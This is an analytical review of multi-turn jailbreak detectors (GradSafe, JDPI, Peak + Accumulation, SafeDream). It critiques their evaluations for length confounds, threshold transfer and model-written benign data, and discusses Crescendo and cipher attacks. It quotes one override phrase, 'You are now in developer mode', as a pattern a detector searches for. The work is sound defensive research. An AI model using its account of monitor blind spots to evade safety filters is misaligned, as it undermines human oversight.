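Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, try another remedy. They found that failed agent episodes run longer than successful ones because of retries and stalls, and that longer paths are more curved simply because they are longer. They therefore record exactly one internal state per turn, which they say removes the confound. This makes individual steps comparable, but their main comparison averages curvature over each whole episode, so the averages for long episodes include late turns that short episodes never reach. Comparing episodes at the same turn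 number is safer, which they also do for their mathematics tasks.

### Cutting every conversation to six turns

To deal with the confound, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the first six turns of each conversation and excluded conversations with fewer than six. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successful attacks.

Averaged over ten random train-test splits, the AUROC was now between 0.653 and 0.700. Logistic regression with the word-based encoder did best. At the default threshold it caught 68% of the successes, and its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the failures. Length had accounted for most of the original performance, but the two classes still differed in some other way.

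It is hard to say what that was, because no group of features mattered consistently across both encoders and both classifiers. With the word-based encoder, the most reliable features were the longest unbroken decline along a dimension and the timing of unusually low values. With the embedding model, the most reliable feature was path length. Ozmen and Majumdar interpret the declines as the target gradually giving in, which is possible, but they don't check this against the text of the conversations.

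Path length no longer depends on turn count here, because every conversation has twelve messages and eleven steps. The amount of text can still differ, since each reply can be any length up to 1,024 tokens. A target that keeps refusing will probably write short, similar replies, which would change the distances between messages. (The program deletes up to two refusals per attack, but a target can refuse more often than that.) Refusals are a good sign that an attack is failing, but detecting them doesn't require geometry. Baselines that counted refusals or reply tokens would show how much the path features add, but the study includes neither.

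To see how early the signal appears, Ozmen and Majumdar removed turns from the end of the conversations and retrained the classifiers on the remaining turns. They also tested Llama Guard 4, a newer version of the safety classifier that did well on CRA-Bench. The table gives AUROC for a single random split. The two path classifiers use the word-based encoder.

| Turns kept | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Llama Guard 4 |
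|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.682 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.659 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.622 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.651 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.586 | 0.488 |

Logistic regression still scored 0.61 with only two turns, while Llama Guard fell to chance. Ozmen and Majumdar conclude that monitoring a conversation's path is most valuable early on, when content filters are weakest.

The comparison with Llama Guard doesn't support this, because every conversation in the test is an attack. A perfect attack detector would flag all of them and score an AUROC of 0.5. The path classifiers had also trained on these data to predict success, whereas Llama Guard had not. Llama Guard did miss most of the attacks. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 12% of the six-turn conversations and 6% of the two-turn ones. That is a weakness if the opening turns already reveal an attack, but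 AUROC doesn't measure it here. There is no comparable figure for the path classifiers, because a detector that flags many attacks might flag ordinary chats just as often.

### The successes that lasted long enough

Truncating conversations to six turns changes which ones are in the test as well as how long they are. It reduces the successes from about 5,240 to about 640, but the failures only from about 2,290 to about 2,285. The remaining successes, about 12% of the original number, all came late.

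The range of 0.653 to 0.700 therefore applies to attacks that took at least six turns to work. We can infer little from it about the roughly 4,600 attacks that succeeded by turn five, which an early warning would most need to catch. Leaving those out probably makes the test harder, because an attack that will succeed at turn seven has been unsuccessful for six turns, just like an attack that will fail, while one that succeeds at turn two may look quite different from the start. But nobody has measured this effect, and leaving them out could instead make the test easier.

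Ozmen and Majumdar could have kept many more successful attacks in their two-turn test by taking the first two turns of every attack that lasted at least three, which would still have equalised length. They instead used the same 2,926 conversations as in the six-turn test, so a change in score between rows of the table can't come from a change in which conversations are included. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues keep a fixed group of runs for the same reason. On 63,657 runs that all reached ten turns, their predictor improved from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, when they compared only runs of the same task by the same model.

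The drawback is that membership of a fixed group depends on a conversation's final length, and a monitor can't determine after two turns whether a conversation will reach six. The 0.61 was measured only on conversations that turned out to be long, but the monitor would have to handle the others too.

Another problem with the six-turn window is that some of the 640 successes ended at turn six. In those cases, the classifier's input includes the reply that the judge rated as a success, so the classifier isn't predicting the outcome.

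The five-turn row of the table leaves out the outcome, because every conversation in the group lasted at least six turns and no attack had succeeded by turn five. Logistic regression fell from 0.697 to 0.668 and gradient boosting from 0.682 to 0.659. These drops overstate the effect of seeing the outcome, since removing a turn also removes ordinary evidence. Removing each further turn lowered logistic regression's score by about 0.02, which leaves 0.01 for the visible outcome. That is only a rough estimate, because these differences are about as large as the variation between random splits, but the classifiers clearly stay above chance without seeing the outcome.

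The sixth turn seems to matter more for Llama Guard, which lost 0.053 of its 0.075 margin above chance when that turn was removed. This makes sense because Llama Guard looks for harmful content, which first appears in the sixth turn.

The failures have a selection problem of their own. "Failure" here means only that eight turns weren't enough. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) handles a similar situation with survival analysis, a family of methods for studying how long it takes until something happens. Its subject is models that give a wrong answer when a user keeps pushing back. A conversation that reaches the turn limit without an error counts as censored, meaning that the error might have come later. The quantity of interest is the hazard, the chance that the event happens at turn *t* given that it hasn't happened before:

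h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

where *T* is the turn at which the event occurs. Turn number then serves as the clock, not as evidence about which class a conversation belongs to.

The published totals for PsychoPass allow a rough estimate of how many failed attacks would have succeeded with more turns. About 61% of the attacks succeeded within five turns, which implies a hazard (the chance that an attack still running succeeds on the next turn) of about 17%. Of those still running after turn five, 21.9% succeeded in the next three turns, or about 8% per turn. If the hazard stayed at 8%, raising the limit from eight turns to twelve would turn about 28% of the failures into successes. A classifier that scored one of these attacks as a likely success would be marked wrong only because the attack was cut off at eight turns.

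*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks, partly because turn limits and stopping rules differ between studies.

### Which model was the target

One model wrote all the attacker's messages, but four models wrote the replies. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time against gpt-oss-120b, 69% against Llama 3.1 8B, 80% against Mistral Small and 81% against Qwen 2.5 7B. A classifier that could recognise the target from its replies could use these differences to help predict whether an attack succeeded.

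On the full set, scoring each conversation by its target's success rate gives an AUROC of about 0.66, without using anything about how the individual conversation went. This is in the same range as the results on the six-turn set. The estimate assumes that each target faced the same number of attacks, which fits the overall success rate of 69.6%.

The figure for the six-turn set itself could be higher or lower, depending on how many late successes each target had, which Ozmen and Majumdar don't report. The features don't include the target's name, but they do include a separate path for its replies. Models differ in how much they write and which words they use most, and these differences could easily account for some of the remaining signal.

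The harmful goals raise the same issue, because some are harder to achieve than others. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate it with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It failed once on the easier task and nine times on the harder one. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate scores 0.90 on the 20 runs together, but it scores exactly 0.5 within each task because all ten runs get the same score. Their name for the first figure is pooled AUROC, and they split it up as

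A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

where *w* is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs come from the same model on the same task. In their main datasets *w* is below 0.0007, so the pooled figure says almost nothing about whether a predictor can tell a good run from a bad run of the same task.

Length can likewise be a sign of difficulty. In one of their tests, a baseline with three length features beat the best classifier trained on the model's internal states by 0.03 to 0.09 in pooled AUROC, but scored 0.50 within tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that failed runs were 14% to 112% longer for every coding agent it examined, but that comparing different agents on the same tasks gave the opposite result. Length depended on both the task's difficulty and the agent's ability.

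Ozmen and Majumdar made two attacks for each goal, so when the outcomes differed, they could compare a success with a failure on the same goal and target. Few of those pairs would remain after the six-turn cut, which is another reason to prefer a shorter window. Ozmen and Majumdar report only pooled results, and they don't say whether they kept attacks with the same goal on the same side of the train-test split.

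### The formula behind the 95.1%

Ozmen and Majumdar attribute 95.1% of the classifiers' squared discriminability (*d*²) to length. Discriminability, *d*, is the distance between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Draw one success and one failure at random. The difference between their scores has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, because the two spreads combine. The success scores higher whenever this difference is positive, so

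AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

Now divide the features into those that change with turn count (length) and those that don't (shape). Each group separates the classes by some amount, which Ozmen and Majumdar call its signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. If length and shape are independent within each class, the best combined score has d² = SNR_length² + SNR_shape², like the two sides of a right-angled triangle. This gives

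AUROC = Φ(√((SNR_length² + SNR_shape²) / 2))

Setting SNR_length to zero gives the formula for conversations of equal length. The percentage then follows from the two measured results:

1. With all the features, the AUROC is 0.991. Φ(2.37) = 0.991, so d = √2 × 2.37 = 3.35 and d² is about 11.2.
2. At six turns, the best AUROC is 0.700. Φ(0.524) = 0.700, so SNR_shape = √2 × 0.524 = 0.74 and its square is about 0.55.
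3. That leaves about 10.6 for SNR_length², which is 95.1% of the total.

The percentage applies only to squared distances. On the AUROC scale, shape alone takes a classifier from 0.5 to 0.700, about 41% of the way to 0.991. But shape adds almost nothing to a classifier that already uses length. With SNR_length² at 10.6, length alone would score about 0.9895, and adding shape raises that to 0.991. Length's share also depends on the encoder and classifier, and using the lowest six-turn score, 0.653, raises it to about 97%.

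The assumptions fit the data poorly. The formula assumes that turn count is normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, but every failure has exactly eight turns, so that class has no spread. The calculation also applies the shape signal from the six-turn set to the full set, although the six-turn set contains only 12% of the successes. If early successes differ more from failures in shape, shape's share should be larger. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because an attack that meets little resistance may be both shorter and different in shape.

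Ozmen and Majumdar's calculation uses both AUROCs as inputs and chooses SNR_length to make them agree, so the formula doesn't predict the drop in performance when they equalised length, although they present it that way. Any pair of results in which equalising lowers the score would fit equally well. A real test would score turn count alone on the full set and see whether the AUROC is near 0.9895. By the earlier formula, that would require about 2.1% of the successes to have come on turn eight, which anyone with the dataset could quickly check.

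PsychoPass also offers a mathematical explanation of why a few turns are enough for detection. It bounds the error rate of a classifier using one feature at exp(−d²/8), where *d* is the separation that the feature provides. For the six-turn shape signal, d² = 0.55, so the bound is 93%. This guarantees nothing useful, because random guessing is wrong only half the time. The bound falls below 50% only when *d* exceeds 2.35, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.95. The evidence for an early signal is therefore the measured AUROC of 0.61 at two turns, on attacks that lasted at least six turns.

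## GradSafe on multi-turn dialogue, with the same attacks scored against two benign sets

PsychoPass has no benign dialogues, so it can't show how much a detector's score depends on which benign dialogues the tester picks. Sheta and colleagues tested GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts, on the same set of attacks twice, first against dialogues written by a language model and then against logs of real chats.

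### What GradSafe measures

A gradient measures how a small change to each of a model's parameters would change the model's error on an example. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) computed gradients for an artificial example made up of a user's prompt followed by the reply "Sure". On some parameters, the gradients for harmful prompts pointed in similar directions, while those for harmless prompts did not.

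They found those parameters with only two harmful and two harmless prompts. They split the gradients of a Llama 2 model into about 2.5 million slices (the rows and columns of its parameter matrices) and averaged the gradients from the two harmful prompts to get a reference. They then measured each prompt's cosine similarity to the reference on every slice, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. They kept the slices where the average similarity was more than 1 higher for the harmful prompts than for the harmless ones, which left about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns.

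GradSafe scores a new prompt by its average similarity to the reference over those slices and flags any prompt that scores above 0.25. On two sets of single prompts, it did better than Llama Guard, a classifier fine-tuned on thousands of labeled examples.

Sheta and colleagues rebuilt the reference for Llama 3.1 8B and combined GradSafe with the sliding window described earlier. They discard the model's replies, because the detector is supposed to act before the model answers. With windows of *W* user messages, the rule is

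score(conversation) = max over *t* of S(messages *t* − *W* + 1 to *t*)

S is the GradSafe score of the joined messages. With *W* = 1, each message gets its own score. The comparison method joins all the user messages into one text and scores it once, without taking a maximum.

### The same attacks against Gemini's dialogues and against WildChat

The attacks were the 537 human-written conversations in MHJ. The first benign set was the 183 mostly two-turn dialogues that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. The second was the turn-matched sample of 2,000 WildChat conversations: 740 with two or three user messages, 680 of medium length and 580 long ones.

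With three-message windows, the AUROC was 0.98 against Gemini's dialogues and 0.76 against WildChat. With all messages joined, it fell from 0.98 to 0.74.

Sheta and colleagues also took the threshold with the highest F1 in the first comparison and applied it to the second. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. At that threshold, GradSafe flagged 16 of 183 Gemini dialogues (8.7%) and 1,817 of 2,000 WildChat conversations (90.9%).

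Based on the published figures, a new threshold would not fix GradSafe's false alarms on WildChat. An F1 of 0.974 with 16 false alarms means that the threshold caught 525 of the 537 attacks. The attacks and their scores are the same in both comparisons, so it catches the same 525 when the negatives come from WildChat. To catch 98% of these attacks, the detector therefore has to flag 91% of ordinary chats. A threshold that flags only 10% of the chats catches 40% of the attacks.

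The WildChat figures are somewhat too pessimistic. When Sheta and colleagues checked the sample by hand, they found jailbreak templates and other adversarial-looking text, and they kept these conversations because real traffic contains them. Keeping them is reasonable for estimating how often a deployed filter would fire, but some of the "false" alarms may be correct, and the researchers don't report how many.

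### Why keeping the highest score leaks length

The two benign sets differ in length as well as realism, and the scoring rule is sensitive to length. Suppose that GradSafe's scores were pure noise, with every message in either class getting a random number from the same distribution. Compare an attack with *m* messages to a benign dialogue with *n*. The highest of the *m* + *n* scores is equally likely to fall on any message, so

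P(attack scores higher) = m / (m + n)

With three messages against one, as in the CoSafe detection data, a random-number generator has an AUROC of 0.75.

False alarms also become more likely as conversations get longer, as they did for the turn-by-turn filter described earlier. If messages are independent, a 3% false-alarm rate per message gives a 5.9% chance of at least one false alarm over two messages and 21.6% over eight. The growth should be slower in practice because messages in one conversation resemble each other and neighbouring windows share text.

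One of Sheta and colleagues' side experiments happens to measure the effect. They repeated the WildChat comparison using Qwen 2.5 7B and applied a single threshold, taken from the Llama experiments, to every window size. Scoring the joined text once flagged 38.8% of the chats, seven-message windows flagged 64.3%, and single-message windows flagged 82.9%. In chats with up to seven user messages, the last seven-message window is the whole joined text, so the extra alarms from seven-message windows come entirely from windows that ended earlier. In longer chats, the windows also leave out some text, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect.

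The same thing happens with tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal states. A probe scores every token and must then combine the scores. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short prompts and tested on long ones, which averaged over 900,000 tokens and were made by adding whole code repositories to ordinary coding questions.

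| How the probe combines scores | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token score, summed over several parts of the probe | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest average over ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging has the opposite problem on long inputs: it can miss an attack, because a short harmful request hardly changes the mean over a million tokens. The third rule also keeps a maximum but works much better, so a maximum doesn't have to produce many false alarms on long inputs, provided harmless text very rarely produces a high window score.

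Sheta and colleagues recommend thresholds that depend on conversation length. If messages are independent, holding the false-positive rate at 5% for every conversation means allowing 2.5% per message in two-message dialogues but only 0.64% in eight-message ones. The drawback is that an attacker can make the filter more lenient by prolonging the conversation.

### How much of the drop is due to length

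Sheta and colleagues say the Gemini set overstates performance because its dialogues are cleaner and shorter. Their experiment changed both properties at once, so it can't separate their effects, but we can estimate how much the number of windows could affect performance.

This estimate assumes that windows are independent and that short, medium and long WildChat chats typically have 2.5, 5 and 8 messages. The 8.7% false-positive rate on Gemini's two-message dialogues implies that about 4.5% of windows score above the threshold. At that rate, GradSafe would flag about 20% of the WildChat chats, which are longer. It flagged 91%, which would require about 47% of windows to score above the threshold, ten times the rate in Gemini's dialogues. Most of the increase must therefore come from the content of the windows rather than their number.

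The AUROC figures support this. Even if message scores were random, taking the maximum would give an AUROC of around two thirds for attacks of MHJ's lengths against two-message dialogues, so the maximum could have contributed to the 0.98. But the joined text has only one score per conversation, and its AUROC still fell by 0.24, slightly more than the 0.22 for three-message windows.

These estimates cover only the number of windows. The amount of text in a window could also change its gradient. WildChat users paste in essays and code, the sampling matched turns but not tokens, and Sheta and colleagues report no text lengths for any of the three sets. They could easily separate the two causes with data they already have. Scoring the two-turn attacks against Gemini's dialogues would equalise length while keeping the negatives synthetic. Scoring all the attacks against only the two-turn WildChat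 chats would leave the lengths unequal while using real conversations as negatives.

Evidence also comes from single-prompt tests, where turn count can't play any part. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran GradSafe on four models, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At those thresholds, GradSafe flagged between 7.8% and 30.4% of real user prompts from ToxicChat and between 9.6% and 28.6% of those from WildChat.

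The lowest rates come from Llama 2, the only model for which they could use the official GradSafe settings. They set each threshold on just 200 prompts, and by their calculation chance could raise a 5% rate to about 9%, so the Llama 2 result is weak evidence. The other models' rates are much too high for chance to explain. These results rule out turn count as the cause, but the amount of text remains a possible cause because real prompts can be longer than curated ones.

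Thresholds don't transfer perfectly between two sets of real logs either. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested several monitors on opening messages of at most 512 tokens. Thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat messages flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M. That error is much smaller than the one Sheta and colleagues found, which suggests that any real logs are a better basis for a threshold than dialogues written to be harmless.

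Mishra and colleagues' CoSafe threshold shows the same failure when the original negatives have only one turn. It flagged every ShareGPT chat. Their CRA-Net thresholds, which came from eight-turn sessions, did better. They flagged 11.6% of about 1,000 ShareGPT chats with the first version of CRA-Bench and 20.0% with the paraphrased version.

### Results by conversation length

On the full WildChat comparison, Sheta and colleagues got their best AUROC, 0.810, with one-message windows. It fell to 0.787 with two messages, 0.761 with three and 0.736 with seven.

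Short windows did best even on long conversations. Among conversations with seven or more user messages, one- and two-message windows both scored 0.86, three-message windows scored 0.84, and the joined text scored 0.74. The proposed explanation is dilution: the harmful part of an attack is often one message, and joining it to harmless ones moves the gradient away from the reference.

This explanation fits Llama but doesn't seem to be general. On Qwen, the joined text did best, at 0.59, and every window size scored between 0.55 and 0.57. These scores are so close that their order may not mean much.

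The 0.86 is the best evidence in the study that GradSafe detects something in human-written attacks apart from length. Attacks and chats are both long in that group, so random scores should give about 0.5. But the group has no upper limit on length, and matching its total size doesn't match the lengths inside it. If the attacks there averaged nine messages and the chats fourteen, random scores would give about 0.39; with the averages swapped, they would give about 0.61. A turn-count baseline for each group would settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

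The attack and benign sets also have a small mismatch among the shortest conversations. Li and colleagues report that 91.62% of the attacks have more than one turn, which is 492 of the 537, so 45 have a single message. Sheta and colleagues dropped all one-turn chats before sampling WildChat, so the benign set has none. If the rest of the distribution matches exactly, turn count alone has an AUROC of 0.46 instead of 0.5. This works slightly against the detector, so it doesn't undermine their results, but it shows that "length-matched" sets need checking even when researchers did the matching themselves.

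### Crescendo attacks and the 51 failed runs

Sheta and colleagues then replaced the human-written attacks with 149 successful Crescendo attacks and kept the WildChat conversations. The table gives the AUROC on Llama for different window sizes. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Attacks | 1 message | 2 messages | 3 messages | 7 messages | All joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
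| MHJ (537) | 0.810 | 0.787 | 0.761 | 0.736 | 0.738 |
| Crescendo successes (149) | 0.502 | 0.365 | 0.305 | 0.301 | 0.316 |
| Crescendo, all runs (200) | 0.586 | 0.489 | 0.447 | 0.448 | 0.472 |
| Failed runs only (51) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

They conclude that GradSafe's ranking on Crescendo is no better than chance with single messages and worse than chance with longer windows. But they reused the WildChat sample that matches the lengths of MHJ, and the Crescendo attacks are shorter, with a median of three user messages. This reintroduced the length confound, now with the attacks as the shorter class.

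Chance is then below 0.5 for a rule that keeps the highest message score. With random message scores and the same typical chat lengths as before, the rule would get about 0.41 on three-message attacks. The measured 0.502 is higher, so single messages may carry a little information about Crescendo.

Length doesn't explain the whole result. Three-message windows scored 0.305, well below 0.41, and the joined text scored 0.316 with no maximum taken. Sheta and colleagues read some of the successful attacks and found that the user's messages were formal and neutral, while the harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't receive. Ordinary WildChat users write more emotionally and sometimes ask about sensitive topics, which may push the gradients of their messages closer to the harmful reference. This explanation seems plausible, but they don't test it, for example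 by scoring the replies as well.

The third row of the table comes from a pipeline fault that Sheta and colleagues themselves caught. They ran Crescendo on 200 harmful goals, and 51 runs crashed because the attacking model's prompt exceeded its 8,192-token limit. These runs left no transcripts, so the pipeline stored each original HarmBench request as a one-message conversation and kept it among the attacks.

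Those 51 entries are blunt harmful requests, the kind GradSafe was designed to detect. Including them raised the single-message AUROC from 0.5018 to 0.5856, which would have made a detector that fails on Crescendo seem slightly effective. Sheta and colleagues excluded the entries from their main claims and published both numbers.

The AUROC for a mix of attack types is the average of each type's AUROC, weighted by the number of attacks of that type. The table's last row follows from this. For example, the single-message figure is (200 × 0.5856 − 149 × 0.5018) / 51, or about 0.83. The single-message attacks scored well even though each had only one chance to get a high score. Counting turns would have revealed the fault immediately, because a quarter of the attacks had one message and none of the WildChat chats did.

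The last row is a second measurement of the effect of taking the maximum. A one-message conversation has the same score at every window size, so any change along the row must come from the WildChat chats. The AUROC rises from 0.88 with seven-message windows to 0.93 with the joined text. For most chats, these two settings differ only in whether earlier windows can raise the score, so taking the maximum lowered the AUROC by 0.05 here.

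Excluding the crashed runs was the right decision, but it probably left Sheta and colleagues with attacks that are shorter and easier than Crescendo attacks in general. The attacker's prompt presumably fills up as the conversation goes on, so the runs lost to the token limit were probably the long ones, in which the target kept refusing. The stopping rule in PsychoPass probably had a similar effect. All 149 runs that finished were successes, so the reported 74.5% success rate is the share of runs that didn't crash.

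### Flagging a conversation if any turn looks harmful

Many detectors flag a conversation as soon as one turn scores above the threshold. This is the same as applying the threshold to the highest turn score, so the result depends on conversation length in the same way.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, used this rule on TomGibbs, a dataset of attacks that hide words with a simple cipher. Each example exists both as one complete prompt and as a series of user messages. Their test set has 568 harmful examples and 328 benign ones, 160 of which contain harmful-sounding words but have a harmless aim.

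The table gives the share of benign examples flagged by each of two detectors that use the same text encoder. The first is an ordinary classifier. The second, JDPI, groups the harmful and benign training examples into clusters and checks whether a new input is closer to a harmful cluster or a benign one.

| Input | Classifier | JDPI |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompt | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Any turn, each message alone | 100% | 51.2% |
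| Any turn, each message with the earlier ones | 100% | 22.0% |

Repeated chances for a false alarm under the any-turn rule can't explain the classifier's 100% false-positive rate. If each turn had an independent 10.7% chance of a false alarm, conversations would need about 50 turns for the classifier to be expected to flag virtually all 328 examples. Qiu and Li chose the thresholds on complete prompts and kept them for partial conversations, so the detectors received a different kind of input as well as more of it. The classifier probably gives high scores to partial conversations of any sort.

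JDPI's false alarms depend heavily on vocabulary. When given the earlier messages, it flagged none of the 168 completely benign conversations but 45% of the benign conversations with harmful-sounding words. More turns raise the risk of a false alarm here mainly by giving the user more chances to use such a word.

JDPI's advantage over the classifier also depends on when training stopped. Qiu and Li refined the encoder in five rounds and report the fifth. After the fourth, the classifier flagged 30.5% of the benign conversations when it read the earlier messages, and its accuracy was higher than JDPI's. Before the first round, both detectors flagged everything. The paper gives no turn counts for either class, so we can't calculate how much the any-turn rule contributes.

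### Adding persistence to the highest score

J Alex Corll's *Peak + Accumulation* describes a detector that works without a language model. It searches each user message for suspicious phrases in several categories, each with a weight. "You are now in developer mode" is an example of role confusion, which has a weight of 0.5. Corll rejected averaging the message scores, because an attack with a weak match in every message would then never score higher than one weak match. His formula starts from the highest message score and adds to it:

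score = peak + 0.45 × (share of messages that match) + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1)

There are also bonuses for rising scores and for near-identical repeated messages. The detector flags any conversation that reaches 0.7.

As a conversation continues, the peak and the number of categories can rise but never fall, while the share of matching messages falls each time the user writes something ordinary. An attack that matches one category in every message gets the same score whether it has two messages or twenty.

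A harmless chat might contain one role-confusion phrase, for example because the user is setting up a story. With two messages, the chat scores 0.5 + 0.45/2 = 0.725, and the detector flags it. With three, it scores 0.65 and passes. If the user later uses a phrase from a second category, the detector flags the chat at any length up to 18 messages. With phrases from three categories, it flags the chat at any length.

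Corll's 10,066 benign test conversations consist of 10,000 from WildChat, 60 that mix one suspicious message with three or four ordinary ones, and 6 written by hand. He kept only WildChat conversations with at least three user messages and no toxic turns. By default, the detector runs on any conversation with two or more messages, and in a two-message chat a single role-confusion phrase is enough to trigger it. The length filter removes those chats, so the published false-positive rate of 1.20% may be too low for ordinary traffic.

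The detector passed all 60 mixed conversations, but this result adds little. A single match from one category can't reach 0.7 in a conversation with three or more messages, so the formula guaranteed the result unless a message matched more than one category.

Of the 588 attacks, 9 were written by hand, with three or four user messages each. The other 579 are the assembled conversations mentioned earlier, which use phrases from the WildJailbreak collection. Corll built 179 of these from a single category and 300 from several. The remaining 100 start with harmless messages and then rise in score. The paper doesn't give turn counts for the 579, so readers can't compute a length-only baseline from it.

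The recipes also determined how densely the suspicious phrases occur. Detection jumped from 77.4% to 89.8% when Corll raised the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.400. Under the formula, an attack whose only matches have a weight of 0.3 crosses the threshold at a persistence weight of 0.400 only if every message matches. About 73 attacks therefore had a suspicious phrase in every message, a pattern real attackers would have no reason to imitate.

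With the final settings, the detector caught 90.8% of the attacks. Corll describes this as a held-out result, but his tuning sweep covers the same numbers of conversations, 588 and 10,066, and gives the same result at the chosen setting. The 588 are also all the attacks he built, so they can't be a 20% sample of a larger set.

He also tried the formula on a set of Crescendo-style attacks, and it caught none of them. He treats these attacks as out of scope because their messages contain no suspicious phrases for a pattern search to find.

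## Benign dialogues written by a model to match the attacks

Matching turn counts, as Sheta and colleagues did with WildChat, doesn't remove differences in who wrote the conversations. Suppose a classifier can tell a model's writing from a person's 95% of the time, using formatting, vocabulary and typical message length. On a test set in which a model wrote all the attacks and people wrote all the benign dialogues, it would detect attacks with 95% accuracy without using any information about harm. If one model wrote both classes, the same classifier would do no better than chance, and any remaining differences between the classes should come mostly from the aim of the conversations.

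A secondary reason to use matched-generator negatives is the one Hu and colleagues point out: naturally occurring safe conversations rarely have the structure of a jailbreak. A detector that flags every long technical conversation about chemistry will score well if the benign examples are small talk. Chat logs contain few of the harmless dialogues that would reveal this flaw, but a model can write thousands of them.

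The idea predates the 2026 benchmarks. TomGibbs, the 2024 dataset of cipher attacks mentioned earlier, already had benign counterparts in the same formats as its attacks.

To match the attacks, benign dialogues need the same model on each side of the conversation as in the attacks, and the same rules for stopping and for deciding which dialogues to keep. An attack is usually a live exchange in which one program writes the user's messages, another model answers, and a stopping rule ends the conversation. Using the same model is not enough if it writes a whole benign dialogue in one go, playing both parts, because the replies then come from a different writer and the "user" never has to deal with an unexpected answer.

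### Objections to matched negatives

The most common objection to model-written benign dialogues is that real users don't talk that way. GradSafe raised far more false alarms on WildChat than on Gemini's dialogues, so a false-positive rate measured on model-written negatives is a poor guide to the rate in deployment. This objection seems decisive against using such negatives to set a threshold, but much weaker against using them to compare detectors. A detector that can't distinguish an attack from a close harmless copy hasn't learned to recognise the attack's aim, however well it does on real traffic. A detector that can distinguish them may still raise too many false alarms on real chats, so a developer needs to test on both model-written and real dialogues.

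A more awkward problem is that telling a model to be harmless may change more than the aim. A model with a harmful goal has to approach it indirectly, give reasons for asking and rephrase when the target refuses. Told to write a harmless dialogue, the same model may produce tidy questions and answers with a thank-you at the end. Some of these differences are part of what makes a conversation an attack, and a detector is right to use them. Others, such as shorter messages or a cheerful ending, are side effects of the prompt. (CRA-Bench's twins about famous people are a case of this, since a choice meant to make them harmless also changed how far they drifted.)

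None of the three constructions described below comes with a measurement of this effect. It could be measured by generating two sets of benign dialogues, one by giving the attack program a harmless goal and the other by asking the model for a harmless conversation. Neither set contains harm, so a classifier that can tell them apart is detecting the effect of the instructions.

A detector can still learn how one particular model writes concealed attacks, and those habits may not carry over to another generator. Learning them raises the detector's score on a test set from the same model, so only a test set with both attacks and benign dialogues from a different generator can reveal the problem.

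### Dialogues on each attack's topic

*SafeDream* presents a detector that tries to raise an alarm before the target model complies with an attack. Its tests use three existing collections of attacks. The largest, XGuard-Train, has 30,695 jailbreaks averaging about five turns. The other two are SafeDialBench, with about 4,000 conversations, and SafeMTData, with about 1,700 that average 8.7 turns. The benign dialogues for all three come from the same procedure:

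1. Extract the topic from the first user message of an attack.
2. Ask GPT-4o for a harmless conversation on that topic with a similar number of turns.
3. Run three safety classifiers (HarmBench's classifier, GPT-4o and MD-Judge) on every turn.
4. If any turn is flagged, have GPT-4o write a new dialogue.

According to the paper, this leaves the way a conversation develops as the only signal that distinguishes the classes. That claim is too strong, because the generators also differ. XGuard-Train's attacks come from X-Teaming, a system of several cooperating agents, while GPT-4o wrote every benign dialogue. A detector that recognised GPT-4o's scripted dialogues would do well on all three test sets.

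GPT-4o was asked to write a similar number of turns, but the paper doesn't report how many it wrote. The procedure doesn't control the amount of text, and the paper includes no length-only baseline.

The missing counts matter because the detector adds up evidence over the conversation. At each turn it computes

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + Λ_t − κ)

where Λ_t is the log-odds of its risk score at turn *t* and κ is the average log-odds in benign conversations. It raises an alarm when G passes a threshold, or somewhat earlier if a simulation of the next three turns looks bad enough. In a harmless conversation G should stay near zero, but every extra turn is another chance to cross the threshold. If GPT-4o's dialogues ran a turn or two short, the false-positive rate would fall without the detector being any better.

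One result suggests that GPT-4o's style isn't a large part of the signal. Style should show in every turn, so a classifier that looks at turns separately ought to detect it, but a small network of this kind reached an AUROC of only 0.517. A second experiment suggests the opposite. *SafeDream* reports results for its system without the component that links turns together, a change the paper says reduces the system to single-turn classification. This version still caught 83.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 9.8%. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.830 × (1 − 0.098), or about 0.75. The two experiments may have used different inputs, so they don't settle how much of the signal is style.

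### How filtering hides false alarms

Checking GPT-4o's output makes sense because the model could accidentally write something harmful when asked for a harmless dialogue on a dangerous topic. But steps 3 and 4 also remove every harmless dialogue that safety classifiers flag, and those are the kind that cause false alarms.

Let *f* be the share of GPT-4o's harmless dialogues that the three classifiers flag, *a* the detector's false-positive rate on those dialogues, and *b* its rate on the rest. Then

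rate on everything GPT-4o wrote = f × a + (1 − f) × b

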